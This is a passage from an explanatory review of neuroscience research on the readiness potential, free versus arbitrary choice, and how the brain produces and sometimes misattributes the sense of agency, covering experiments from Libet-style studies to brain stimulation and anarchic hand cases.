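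The EEG showed a clear readiness potential (RP) over the last half-second before the press in arbitrary trials, but in deliberate trials the voltage did not differ significantly from zero. Yet a later signal, the difference between the two hemispheres as one hand prepares to move, was about the same in both conditions. People prepared the keypress either way, so the RP cannot simply be a sign of preparing to move.

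### Is the readiness potential really absent?

A smaller RP in deliberate trials would already make it risky to generalise from Libet's task. Maoz and colleagues make the stronger claim that the RP is absent, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their first analysis, the Bayes factors for an RP in deliberate trials were 0.47 for hard decisions and 0.97 for easy ones, neither of which is clear evidence for or against an RP. They then used the period from 1 to 0.5 seconds before the press as the voltage baseline, and the Bayes factor for all deliberate trials together was 0.332, about at the conventional cut-off for evidence of absence. A reviewer objected that an RP that builds slowly would already be present in that period, so subtracting the baseline would hide part of the signal.

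The slope of the voltage, which does not depend on the baseline, supports the claim better. Over the last second before deliberate decisions, Bayes factors favoured no slope for both hard decisions (0.09) and easy ones (0.31). However, five of the 18 volunteers did have a significant slope before deliberate decisions, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones.

Response times also differed, averaging 2.33 seconds in deliberate trials and 0.99 in arbitrary ones. To reduce this gap, Maoz and colleagues compared each person's faster deliberate trials with their slower arbitrary trials, which brought the averages to 1.63 and 1.40 seconds. The difference in the RP remained. It also remained when they used a filter that removed less of the slow activity.

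Two other objections are harder to answer. In arbitrary trials, people could pick a key before the causes appeared, but not in deliberate ones. Also, a positive voltage that builds up at the back of the head while people weigh options could spread to the electrode above the SMA and cancel a negative RP there.

### Contrary results

Several experiments have found an RP before decisions with something at stake. The largest, *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025), had 50 people squeeze a left or right handgrip to choose between amounts of virtual paint. Filling a bucket with paint earned money in some blocks and nothing in others. The team, which included Maoz, expected the RP to be the same or smaller before rewarded choices, but it was larger. The evidence was modest, with Bayes factors between about 2 and 4 depending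 on the comparison, but the difference in response times can't explain the result, because unrewarded choices took 2.32 seconds and easy rewarded ones 2.37.

Effort or reward, rather than having a reason to choose one option, may explain the larger readiness potential (RP). People squeezed harder for money, using 35 per cent of their personal range compared with 32 per cent, and earlier research had linked greater effort to a larger RP. Pech and colleagues also cite two experiments in which a reward increased the RP even though the choice was arbitrary.

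Verbaarschot and colleagues designed a computer game in which players try to free a captive whale. Friends and hunters gather on both sides of a hill, and the player decides whether, when and on which side to wash them away. Another group played a version with similar pictures but no goal. The readiness potential did not differ between the groups.

Blignaut and van den Heever (2022), in *Prevalence of a Late Readiness Potential During a Deliberate Decision-Making Task*, asked people to convict or acquit one of two alleged criminals. In deliberate blocks, they told participants that the cases were unsolved and that their answers would count towards selecting a mock jury. A readiness potential (RP) preceded both these decisions and the arbitrary ones. However, Blignaut and van den Heever filtered out slow activity to study only the late part of the RP, whereas Libet's argument depends on the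 early part.

Nann, Cohen and colleagues (2019, *To jump or not to jump*) recorded readiness potentials in two semi-professional cliff divers before 192-metre bungee jumps and one-metre jumps. The potentials were similar in onset and size, but with only two jumpers, the study could easily have missed a difference. Both divers also made more than a dozen jumps from the high platform, so on later jumps they may have decided to jump long before they chose the moment.

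| Experiment | People in the RP analysis | What set the moment of acting | RP when something was at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maoz and colleagues | 18 | Reaching a decision | Absent or much smaller |
| Pech and colleagues | 48 | The person, after at least a second | Larger |
| Verbaarschot and colleagues | About 40, in two groups | The player | No difference found |
| Blignaut and van den Heever | 24 | The person, with a prompt after 10 seconds | Late part present |
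| Nann and colleagues | 2 | The jumper | No difference found |

Pech and colleagues note that the last three experiments lacked statistics that could show the RPs were the same, so their null results may only reflect small samples. Still, the findings in the table could be reconciled if the RP depends on whether the *moment* of acting is arbitrary. In Maoz's deliberate trials, people pressed when they finished comparing the causes, which left little room to pick a moment. The whale's rescuer and the bungee jumper had reasons for what they did but could have done it slightly sooner or later.

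The skipping experiment by Khalighinejad and colleagues fits this pattern. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* explains that participants had a reason to skip, because the session lasted an hour and long waits could reduce their final reward. But nothing favoured skipping at one moment rather than another, and an RP preceded the skips. A direct test would give people good reasons in every trial, then have them respond immediately in some blocks and whenever they liked in others. If the RP appeared only when they could choose the moment, Libet's results would apply to the timing of reasoned actions but not to the choice of what to do.

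### What counts as evidence for a preference?

The stochastic accumulator (see "What is the readiness potential?") came from research on perception, where the evidence is what a person sees and there is a correct answer. For a choice based on preference, the evidence is anything that makes one option seem better to the person choosing. Fong and Feuerriegel's *Are we ever truly free to make decisions?* gives the example of choosing between a doughnut and a tart. Remembering how good the last doughnut was would be evidence for the doughnut, and having eaten one yesterday might be evidence against it. Nobody else can say which choice is correct, so researchers can only check whether it fits the person's other choices or what she has said she likes.

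Maoz and colleagues modeled this idea by extending the stochastic accumulator. Each of the two causes has its own accumulator, and the first to reach a threshold of 0.3 determines the choice. The constant input to each accumulator now reflects how much the person values that cause.

| Easy trials | Input, preferred cause | Input, other cause | Leak (k) | Noise (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
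| Arbitrary | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

Without noise, each accumulator's value would approach its input divided by its leak. In deliberate trials, that limit is 0.44 for the preferred cause and 0.12 for the other, so only the preferred cause's accumulator would reach the threshold. It would take about 2.2 seconds, close to the 2.13 seconds people took. In arbitrary trials, both accumulators would reach the threshold without noise, after about 2.1 and 2.7 seconds. But the noise is nearly three times as strong as in deliberate trials, so it usually pushes one of them over the threshold much sooner, and either can get there first. People responded after 0.98 seconds on average.

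In this model, noise largely determines the choice when there is no reason to prefer either cause, but has little influence when one is clearly better. There is therefore less reason to worry that noise might make choices less responsive to reasons. The weak leanings that Soon and colleagues decoded should likewise matter most when the reasons favor neither option.

Maoz and colleagues assumed in their model that an unspecified "Region X" makes deliberate decisions, and that activity in the SMA has no threshold to reach during those decisions. The average recorded over the SMA comes out almost flat because of that assumption, so the model does not independently explain the missing RP.

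### Free and forced choices

In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) looked for a build-up of evidence in the EEG of 49 adults. Participants collected coloured balloons for an imaginary party, choosing between two colours in free trials and taking the only colour offered in forced trials. They pressed the same key with the right middle finger as soon as they had decided, and only later indicated the colour, so they could not prepare a different movement for each option. Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86.

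The main signal was a positive voltage over the upper back of the head, which grows during perceptual decisions as evidence comes in. Before both free and forced choices, it rose more steeply when people responded faster and reached about the same level just before the press. A rhythm over the motor cortex that weakens before movement showed a broadly similar pattern. Fong and colleagues found no reliable difference between free and forced choices in either signal just before the press. The RP over the left motor cortex fitted the pattern less well and looked more like late preparation of the hand.

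Researchers dispute whether the positive voltage reflects accumulating evidence. Critics suspect that the brain's reaction to seeing the options can look like a build-up when recordings are aligned to the moment people respond. Fong and colleagues estimated that reaction and subtracted it, which makes this explanation less likely. But they inferred the strength of the evidence from how quickly people chose. Showing that the signal rises faster when someone strongly prefers one colour would be better evidence that it tracks preference. The stakes were also low, so the experiment is better evidence about minor choices, such as choosing a mug, than about major ones, such as choosing a career.

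Free and forced choices would not be equally free even if the same mechanism produced them. A person signs a contract with the same muscles whether she wants the deal or someone is threatening her. Someone who preferred pink to blue could take pink in the free trials, but her preference made no difference to the colour she got in the forced trials. The free choices could therefore respond to a range of reasons that the forced ones could not, even though participants made both kinds of choice themselves. Fong and Feuerriegel make the related point that the evidence in a free choice comes from the person's own preferences, goals and experiences.

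### Arbitrary actions still feel chosen

People feel that they choose arbitrary actions, so Libet's results may still matter even if they apply only to such actions. After each block of 24 decisions, Pech and colleagues' participants answered 11 questions about how much they had willed their actions. The average score was 69.9 out of 100 for unrewarded choices and about 74.6 for rewarded ones. Harder decisions did not feel more willed than easy ones. Participants judged each block as a whole, so their answers may miss differences in what they felt during each action.

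If conscious intentions play no part in arbitrary actions, such as taking one tin of soup rather than another, then in many everyday cases people feel that they are choosing although their conscious intentions do not cause what they do. This would not show that the same error occurs when people choose for reasons, but the feeling of choosing alone could not rule it out.

A missing RP also doesn't show that people make deliberate choices consciously. Maoz and colleagues say they have no positive evidence for this. They did not ask people when they became aware of their decisions, and they expect other brain activity to precede deliberate choices. That activity could be unconscious, and people can also be wrong about their own reasons (see "How often is the sense of agency wrong?"). Fong and Feuerriegel suggest that the brain gathers evidence "quietly" and that the choice happens sooner than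 people realise, but their experiment did not measure awareness. In some choices, people carry out plans they made consciously long before (see "Does a conscious intention help cause the action?"). For a choice made on the spot, researchers could test awareness by interrupting people during the two seconds they spend comparing charities and asking which one they are leaning towards.

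## How does the brain produce the sense of agency?

Participants in a study by Pech and colleagues felt that they willed their choices even when no reward depended on what they chose, so the feeling doesn't require much of a reason for choosing. According to some theories, the feeling comes from the signals that control movement. According to others, it is an inference about causes, like working out why a light went off.

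### Matching predictions with feedback

The *comparator model* began as an explanation of stable vision. When someone looks from left to right, the image sweeps across each retina, yet the room doesn't seem to move. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt, and independently Roger Sperry, proposed that the brain cancels the effect of the eye movement using its command to the eye muscles. The psychologist Chris Frith later applied the idea to people with schizophrenia who feel that an outside force controls their movements (see "How often is the sense of agency wrong?"). Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, trace this history and find no explicit use of the model to explain the sense of agency before 2005.

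When a woman pushes a window open, the model has five steps.

1. Her motor system works out which muscles have to contract and sends them a command.
2. A copy of the command, the *efference copy*, goes to another part of the brain at the same time.
3. There a *forward model*, which she has learned from earlier movements, uses the copy to predict what she will feel and see. It might predict that her hand will be 20 cm further forward in half a second.
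4. Signals from her muscles, joints, skin and eyes show where her hand actually is.
5. The comparator subtracts the prediction from this feedback. If the error is close to zero, she feels that she made the movement. A large error weakens the feeling.

If her hand moves the predicted 20 cm, the error is zero. If a gust pulls the window and carries her hand 35 cm, the error is 15 cm. If a colleague takes her hand and pushes with it, she has issued no command, so there is no prediction and the whole movement counts as error. A match is good evidence that she moved her hand herself, because an outside force would rarely move it exactly the predicted distance at exactly the predicted time.

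The brain can also use the error to correct the movement and use the prediction to weaken sensations that people produce themselves. This weakening, called *sensory attenuation*, would explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves. In 1998, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues found that the same touch felt less ticklish when people produced it themselves. *The Forward Model* links this prediction to the cerebellum, the folded structure beneath the back of the brain.

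The model does not easily explain why agency feels like anything. A perfect match gives an error of zero, and it is unclear how the lack of a signal could produce a feeling of agency. Donald MacKay objected in the 1960s that perfect cancellation would also remove sensations that people do have. Someone who runs a finger along a smooth table predicts the feedback well but still feels the table.

One reply is that the sense of agency comes from reducing errors, not from having none. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) reviews several versions of this idea. Someone crossing loose rocks has to correct her steps constantly, and on this view she feels in control because the corrections work. The idea fits effortful actions better than a practised keystroke, which involves hardly any error to reduce.

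### Could motor commands be enough?

Christensen and Grünbaum argue that a simpler *motor-signal model* explains the feeling of moving one's own body equally well. In this model, the motor command or its copy produces the feeling directly, and a match adds nothing to it, though a mismatch may weaken it. The command and the match occur together in ordinary movements, so we can't tell from everyday experience which of them matters.

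They also doubt that the comparator can explain the feeling of control over outside events. The same finger movement can ring a doorbell or switch on a light, so a copy of the command isn't enough to predict which will happen. To predict the result of turning a car key, a person has to know that the engine takes a moment to start. A comparator that drew on such learned knowledge could make these predictions, but it would be a different mechanism from the one that predicts how an arm will feel.

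To test the comparator model, Christensen and Grünbaum tried to make people feel that they had moved a finger when a machine had moved it. Nine people rested their left hand in a device that could lift their fingers. They had to raise the index finger when a green light came on and keep it still when a yellow one did. In half of the trials, the device lifted the finger at about the time they would have moved it. Electrodes on the forearm showed whether their own muscles had been active.

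In 3,600 trials, people said only 13 times that they had moved when their muscles had been inactive. Eleven of these errors came after a yellow light, or about 1.5 per cent of the roughly 720 trials in which it appeared. In 104 trials, people made the opposite error and denied having moved when their muscles had been active, although one person accounted for 59 of these.

The comparator model could still be correct despite this result, because people who successfully kept still may have issued no command, leaving no prediction for the device to match. In a second experiment, people prepared to lift one finger, but in some trials they got a late signal to lift another, and the device then lifted the finger they had prepared to lift. This is a better test because the preparation could have produced a prediction. Christensen and Grünbaum again failed to produce the illusion. They acknowledge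 that null results prove nothing, and the device moved at a standard speed and time that may not have matched each person's own movements.

The efference copy probably arises before the motor command reaches the motor cortex, perhaps in the SMA. When researchers used a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to move a person's hand so that it tickled their own skin, the sensation did not weaken as it does when people tickle themselves voluntarily.

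In both models, the sense of agency depends on signals from the person's own motor system, so it should track fairly well whether that person performed the action. But neither model covers whether those signals began with a conscious intention.

### Inferring that a thought caused an action

Daniel Wegner's theory of *apparent mental causation* explains the feeling without any special access to motor signals. According to Wegner, people feel that they caused an event when three conditions hold:

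- A thought about the event came shortly before it.
- The event fits the thought.
- No other cause is apparent.

A woman thinks of opening a window, it opens, and nobody else is near it. Because these three conditions are met, she feels that she opened it. If a colleague's hand is also on the frame, the third condition fails and the feeling should weaken. The first condition fails if she was thinking about lunch instead.

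Because the inference uses only these conditions, people can feel they caused an event when they didn't, or lack that feeling when they did. Someone might have a fitting thought just before an event she did not cause, or act without a preceding thought (see "How often is the sense of agency wrong?" for Wegner's experiments). In Wegner's view, unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, and people wrongly infer that the thought caused the action. But the theory of how the feeling arises doesn't depend on that view. Causal inferences can also be correct, as when someone sees a ball move after a kick and infers that the kick moved it. Separate evidence is needed to determine whether the thought helps cause the action (see "Does a conscious intention help cause the action?").

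Wegner's theory explains the sense of agency over outside events more easily than the comparator model does, because a thought such as "the light will go on" can match the event however the switch works. It explains habitual actions less easily, since a driver who signals a turn without thinking about it doesn't feel that somebody else moved the lever. The comparator model handles such cases well, because the motor system issues a command whether or not the driver thinks about the action.

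### Weighting the cues

The two accounts are compatible if the brain uses both kinds of evidence. On the *cue combination* view, the brain combines motor signals, sensations, prior thoughts and the visible situation to infer who caused an event, and gives more weight to more reliable cues. Pryke, Jayachandran and Martin (2025), in *The causal neural substrates underpinning prospective and retrospective sense of agency*, note that motor signals are usually the least noisy cue but that other information can outweigh them.

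The standard formula comes from research on perception. Suppose that two cues give the estimates s₁ and s₂ of the same quantity, and that their errors are independent, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The most precise weighted average is

combined estimate = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂

where w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁

Suppose the woman and a colleague push a heavy window together. From the feel of the push, she seems to be supplying 90 per cent of the force, with a standard deviation of 10 points. From what she can see, her share seems to be 40 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The two reliabilities are 1/100 and 1/400, so the feel gets a weight of 0.8 and the sight 0.2. Her combined estimate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 per cent.

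Now suppose her hands are numb with cold, which raises the standard deviation of the feel to 40. Its reliability falls to 1/1,600, so the weights reverse and the estimate becomes 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50 per cent. She feels much less responsible for the movement, although she is pushing as hard as before and the estimate from each cue is the same.

Averaging makes sense only if both cues concern the same event, so the brain also has to judge whether an action and an outcome are related. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* treats the sense of agency as confidence that the action caused the outcome. The model adapts an explanation of ventriloquism, in which people hear a voice coming from a puppet because they infer that the sound and the moving mouth have a common source.

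For instance, someone presses an unmarked switch, thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that it controls a particular lamp. The lamp comes on 200 ms later. If that timing is nine times as likely when the switch controls the lamp as when it doesn't, her confidence that it does should rise to 90 per cent. If the lamp instead comes on after a minute, that timing may be equally likely either way, in which case her confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

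Cue combination can fit almost any result if researchers choose the weights after seeing the results. A stricter test would measure the reliability of each cue separately, then use the formula to predict how strongly people feel in control when both cues are present.

### Measuring agency by timing

Testing any of these theories requires a measure of the sense of agency. Researchers can ask people to rate it, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that people may give the answers they think the experimenter wants. Many researchers instead use *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

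In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) had people press a key, which produced a tone 250 ms later. People used Libet's clock to report when they had pressed the key or heard the tone. They placed the press 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier than when either occurred alone, so the interval seemed about 61 ms shorter. When a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made the finger twitch before the tone, they placed the twitch 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later, so the interval seemed longer.

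In 2008 James Moore and Patrick Haggard used binding to look for both prediction and later inference. When a tone usually followed the press, people judged the press to have happened later even in trials without a tone, so they must have been responding to a prediction. When tones were less likely, the shift occurred only when a tone followed, so the tone changed their estimate afterwards. Cue combination predicts both results, provided that binding measures agency.

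### What does binding measure?

A finger twitch from a magnetic pulse is involuntary, but people also know that the magnet caused it, so they have less reason than with a key press to think that their movement caused the tone. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that such causal inferences explain the reversed effect better than the lack of an intention does.

In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to match what people saw and when they saw it in conditions with and without an intentional action. Binding was equally strong in both. *On the Role of Interoception* cites other recent experiments with similar results, and adds that where intention did make a difference, the difference was rather small. *Measures of agency* (Grünbaum and Christensen, 2020) likewise cites evidence that binding depends mainly on how predictable the events are,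 and occurs with involuntary movements whose effects people can predict.

Intention may still increase binding. *Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* reports more binding when people saw a movement as intentional, including movements they only watched. A 2022 meta-analysis also found binding for other people's actions, though less than for one's own. Binding therefore seems to mostly reflect a judgement that one event caused another, perhaps with a small contribution from intention. Stronger binding alone doesn't show that people felt more like the agent.

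Binding, sensory attenuation and ratings may not all measure the same feeling. If they did, people who scored high on one should tend to score high on the others. Grünbaum and Christensen cite two studies, from 2014 and 2017, that found no significant relation between binding and attenuation, and one from 2019 in which such indirect measures did not correlate with ratings. Some researchers, however, have reported a relation between binding and ratings. The two halves of binding may also be separate, since Pryke and colleagues cite evidence that the shift of the action is unrelated to the shift of the tone.

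Noisy measures could explain part of this. If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, their scores will correlate at only about 0.5, even if the things they measure are perfectly correlated. Grünbaum and Christensen propose a more basic explanation, that the term "sense of agency" covers four different things.

| | Own body | Outside events |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell what one caused | Telling one's own finger movement from a machine's | Noticing that a line on a screen departs from the one that one's hand drew |
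| How being in control feels | A feeling of moving | A feeling of having made a tone |

Researchers can measure how accurately people tell their own movements from a machine's by counting errors, as Christensen and Grünbaum did with the device that lifted fingers. They can measure the strength of a feeling only through people's reports or indirect signs. Some questions mix the two. In an influential 2005 experiment, people rated their agreement with the statement "I was the one who produced the tone", which could express either a belief about the cause or the strength of a feeling. The distinction matters for whether the sense of agency tracks actual choice, because someone could be very good at telling her own movements from a machine's while feeling almost nothing when she moves.

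### The brain regions involved

In *Human volition*, Haggard says that the pre-SMA, the front of the prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex underlie voluntary action and also cause the experience of intending and controlling it. *Motor beta oscillations contribute to the temporal binding effect*, by Ulloa, Vastano and colleagues, summarises the usual account, in which motor areas including the SMA send out commands and copies of them, and posterior parietal and upper temporal areas then compare predictions with feedback. One of these areas, the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, is more active when feedback differs from what people expected, so it seems to respond more to a lack of agency than to its presence.

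Ulloa and colleagues recorded the EEG of 28 people who lifted a finger and then estimated the delay between the movement and a tone. The estimates were shorter, indicating more binding, when a rhythm of 15 to 30 cycles per second weakened less around the movement. In an earlier study, where people imagined a movement and a robot did the grasping, there was instead more binding when the rhythm weakened more. The rhythm may well be related to binding, but these results don't show how.

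Recordings like these also can't show that a region helps to produce the feeling. Pryke and colleagues therefore changed the activity of two regions by passing a weak electrical current through the scalp. They stimulated the left temporoparietal junction in half of their 104 participants and the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in the rest. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, is more active when people choose an action than when someone tells them what to do. Each participant had one session with 20 minutes of stimulation and one in which the current stopped after less than a minute.

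Participants saw either an arrow showing which of two keys to press or a double arrow that let them choose. A quarter of a second after the key press, they heard a cash machine, which meant they had won points, or a klaxon, which meant they had lost some. Which sound they heard was random and did not depend on the key they pressed. Half of the participants judged when they had pressed the key, and the other half judged when they had heard the sound.

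With real stimulation, binding averaged 91 ms in the prefrontal group and 55 ms in the temporoparietal group, a significant difference that did not appear with the sham current. This fits the idea that the temporoparietal junction registers a lack of agency, but the evidence is weak. Neither the rise in the prefrontal group nor the fall in the temporoparietal group was significant compared with the sham session, though the fall came close (p = 0.053). In the temporoparietal group, 39 of 52 people correctly guessed which session used the real current, so their expectations may have affected their answers.

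Binding was stronger for wins than for losses (87 ms versus 62 ms), but it was not significantly stronger when people chose the key (77 ms) than when they followed the arrow (72 ms). Prefrontal stimulation also did not specifically strengthen binding for chosen actions, although it had in a 2016 experiment. Pryke and colleagues suggest that the choice meant too little to participants, because neither key gave a better chance of winning and they could not decline to press. It is also possible that participants felt a clear difference between choosing and obeying that binding did not measure.

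To judge whether they control an outcome, people have to work out whether it comes from their own actions or from circumstances beyond their control (University of Oxford, *Brain imaging study reveals how we decide whether we are in control*, 2026). This can take many attempts. Someone who keeps losing a game, for example, has to work out whether she is playing badly or the results are random. Liu, Spiering and colleagues used fMRI and magnetic stimulation to study how people do this (*Two prefrontal-subcortical circuits estimate controllability and reflect its impact on learning*, 2026).

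Confidence in a decision helps people judge whether a bad outcome came from a poor choice or a lack of control. If a player loses after a move she was sure was good, the loss is evidence that her moves don't determine the result, but if she was unsure, she may have chosen badly. Liu and colleagues found that the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, tracked people's confidence in each decision. It then interacted with the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem, to estimate how much control they had. Disrupting the prefrontal region with magnetic stimulation made people worse at learning how much control they had, which is stronger evidence than the scans alone that the region contributes to this learning.

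People's estimates of their control in this kind of task rise and fall with their actual control, so their judgements can track the effect of their choices. These estimates also changed how the brain responded to outcomes, including in midbrain areas associated with dopamine (see "What do brain chemistry and drugs explain?"). But an estimate built over many decisions differs from the immediate feeling of moving one's hand. For example, a player can conclude that a game is random without doubting that she is making the moves.

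### The experience of deciding

Most of these experiments concern control over a movement or its effects. Even in the Kent experiment, where people sometimes chose the key, nobody reported how much the decision felt like their own. Kong proposes studying this directly as *decision-level agency*, the experience of originating a decision or intention and committing to it. Because people can have this experience without moving, it can't depend on comparing a movement with its predicted feedback.

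It is unclear what a comparator for decisions would compare. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* describes a long-standing objection that people can predict how an arm will feel before it moves, but predicting a thought arguably means already thinking it. The paper defends a common mechanism for thought and action by tying agency more closely to producing an action than to observing it. Kong suggests that the feeling of having decided arises when uncertainty between possible intentions falls and one of them becomes stable. This account avoids comparing a thought with a copy of itself, but nobody has yet tested it as an explanation of the feeling.

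Kong cites an experiment in which people reported about as much agency over a tone when they believed a thought had triggered it as when they believed a movement had. This suggests that the sense of agency doesn't require movement. However, the participants were reporting control over a tone, so the experiment doesn't measure the experience of deciding.

Several of Kong's predictions would separate the feeling that a decision is one's own from the feeling of control over movements and their effects. Disrupting prefrontal areas while people form an intention should make the decision feel less like their own, but leave their sense of control over the movement and its result largely intact. Silently committing to one of two options should produce a measurable feeling of agency even if no action follows. People who suddenly have to reverse an intention should feel less in control of what happens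 next.

Kong also predicts that suggestions from generative AI will weaken the feeling of having decided without affecting the feeling of having caused the outcome. Such systems can influence which options a person notices and how she sees the trade-offs, and they adapt their suggestions to her replies. She may then feel fully in control of pressing the button, although the system helped form her intention. Kong proposes comparing choices people make alone with choices they adopt after an AI strongly suggests them. If people rated their feeling of having decided the same in both cases, that feeling would be a poor guide to where the decision came from.

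Soon's experiment with adding and subtracting could be a starting point, because it separated deciding from preparing a finger movement. Researchers could add trials in which they tell participants whether to add or subtract, and ask after each trial how much the decision felt like their own. They would have to ask about confidence separately, since someone who follows her doctor's advice may be sure that the choice is right without feeling that she made it.

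## How often is the sense of agency wrong?

People sometimes feel agency without acting, or act without feeling it. Researchers have produced both errors in the laboratory, and neurologists see both in patients. But some of the best-known cases are not errors about agency. For example, a woman whose arm moves without her intending it is right to feel no agency over the movement.

### Taking credit for someone else's movement

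In *Apparent Mental Causation*, Wegner and Wheatley (1999) tried to make people feel they had intended something another person did. Each of 51 students sat across a table from someone who posed as another volunteer but worked for the experimenters. Both rested their fingertips on a board mounted on a computer mouse and together moved a cursor slowly around a picture of about 50 small objects. After every 30 seconds or so of movement, the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then marked a point on a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

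The student also heard words such as "swan" through headphones and believed they were meant to distract her. In four trials, the experimenters' accomplice had secret instructions to stop the cursor on the object the student heard named. The word came 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. In the other trials, the accomplice let the student choose where to stop.

The timing of the word changed how much students felt they had intended the forced stops. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, reports average scores of 44 when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when it came 5 seconds before. Scores were also higher when the word came 1 second before the stop, and lower when it came just after. Stops that students were free to make themselves averaged 56, so a well-timed word made students feel they had intended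 the accomplice's stops about as much as their own.

The evidence for this effect is modest. The difference was 16 points, against a standard deviation of 24 for the forced stops, and the p-value was about 0.03. The accomplice often failed to force a stop, for instance because the cursor was too far from the object, so only 27 to 40 of the 51 students gave usable scores at each timing, and only eight did so at all four. The analysis assumed that these trials were missing by chance. If students sometimes steered towards an object they had just heard named, forcing a stop there would have been easier, and they would have been right to feel partly responsible. Wegner and Wheatley checked for this using the free stops. Students stopped 7.60 cm from an object they had just heard named, compared with 7.83 cm when the word named something not in the picture, so hearing a name did not noticeably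 draw them to the object.

It is also unclear what the students were mistaken about. *Conscious intention* notes that the experiment appears to show that people can be wrong about whether they intended an action. But the students' hands did move with the board, and they knew someone else was also steering. They may have felt they were contributing to a joint movement, and a student looking for the swan may have been pleased to stop there. Even for their own stops, they chose scores near the middle of the scale. They were wrong about how much they had determined where the cursor stopped, which is a smaller error than feeling that one has moved when one has not.

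Shepherd describes a later experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which this explanation is less plausible. Participants sat facing a mirror with their arms at their sides, while someone else put gloved hands through the armholes of their smock and made gestures. Some participants heard an instruction for each gesture, such as to wave hello, as the hands performed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their control over the arms at 3.00 on average, compared with 2.05 for participants who heard nothing. Even with the instructions, the average rating was below the middle of the scale, and everyone knew that the arms were not theirs.

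### Feeling a movement that never happened

Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce a much stronger error. In *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009) stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. According to the British Psychological Society, three received stimulation to the parietal cortex and four to the premotor cortex, just in front of the primary motor cortex.

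When surgeons applied a weak current to the lower part of the parietal cortex, patients felt a desire to move. Those stimulated on the right side of the brain wanted to move the left hand, arm or foot, and those stimulated on the left side wanted to move their lips or talk. With a stronger current, patients believed they had made these movements, although electrodes recorded no muscle activity. *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will* (Yong, 2009) quotes a patient who first felt "a desire to lick my lips" and, when the surgeons raised the current, said, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?"

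Three patients is a small sample, and their tumours may have changed how the nearby tissue worked. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that magnetic pulses over motor and premotor areas produced a feeling of movement, but pulses over the parietal cortex did not. This does not refute the earlier finding, because the pulses lasted half a second instead of four and mostly reached a different part of the parietal cortex.

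Evidence from brain damage also links the parietal cortex to awareness of intentions. Carota, Desmurget and Sirigu (2010), in *Forward Modeling Mediates Motor Awareness*, describe patients with parietal damage who performed Libet's task. They placed their wish to move about 50 ms before the button press, compared with 239 ms in healthy people. Since the muscles become active 110 to 120 ms before a button registers the press, the patients probably noticed the wish only after the movement had begun. Other patients with parietal damage made hand gestures while watching a mirror that showed either their own hand or an experimenter's. When their own gesture was clumsy and the experimenter's was smooth, they took the experimenter's hand for their own in nearly 90 per cent of trials.

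Some people whose arm is paralysed after a stroke insist that they can move it, a condition called *anosognosia for hemiplegia*. Carota and colleagues describe a doctor asking such a patient to clap. The patient moves the right hand to the middle of the body, as if meeting an imaginary left hand, and says, "Yes, I am clapping." A common explanation is that the brain still issues the command to move, but the damage prevents it from detecting that the arm hasn't moved.

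Fornia, Puglisi and colleagues (2020), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, produced a similar error for a few seconds in patients undergoing brain surgery. The patients kept turning a handle with the right hand, saying "OK" while this was going well or "stop" if they had difficulty. When a current to the premotor cortex stopped the hand, they went on saying "OK" in eight of nine trials. Four other patients answered just after the stimulation instead, and all said they had kept moving. A current to the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and the position of the limbs, also stopped the hand, but those patients noticed every time.

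The comparison with the somatosensory cortex makes it unlikely that patients kept saying "OK" out of habit, though Fornia and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few sites and included no trials designed to catch careless answers. These patients did intend to move and, as far as anyone can tell, their brains had started to carry out the intention, but they were wrong about whether the movement was happening.

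### Acting without feeling it

Wegner and Wheatley cite a patient, first described in 1989, whose left hand grabbed nearby objects, picked at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept. She had the arm tied down at night. She never denied that the hand was hers, but spoke of it as if it had a will of its own. Neurologists call this *anarchic hand* or *alien hand*. Darby and colleagues contrast it with akinetic mutism, in which brain damage leaves people without the motivation to move or speak.

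A woman with an anarchic hand has a sense of ownership without a sense of agency. The hand's movements look purposeful and come from her own motor system, but she did not intend them and often tries to prevent them. A person is the author of an action only if it comes from her own intention, so the woman's lack of a sense of agency seems to be accurate.

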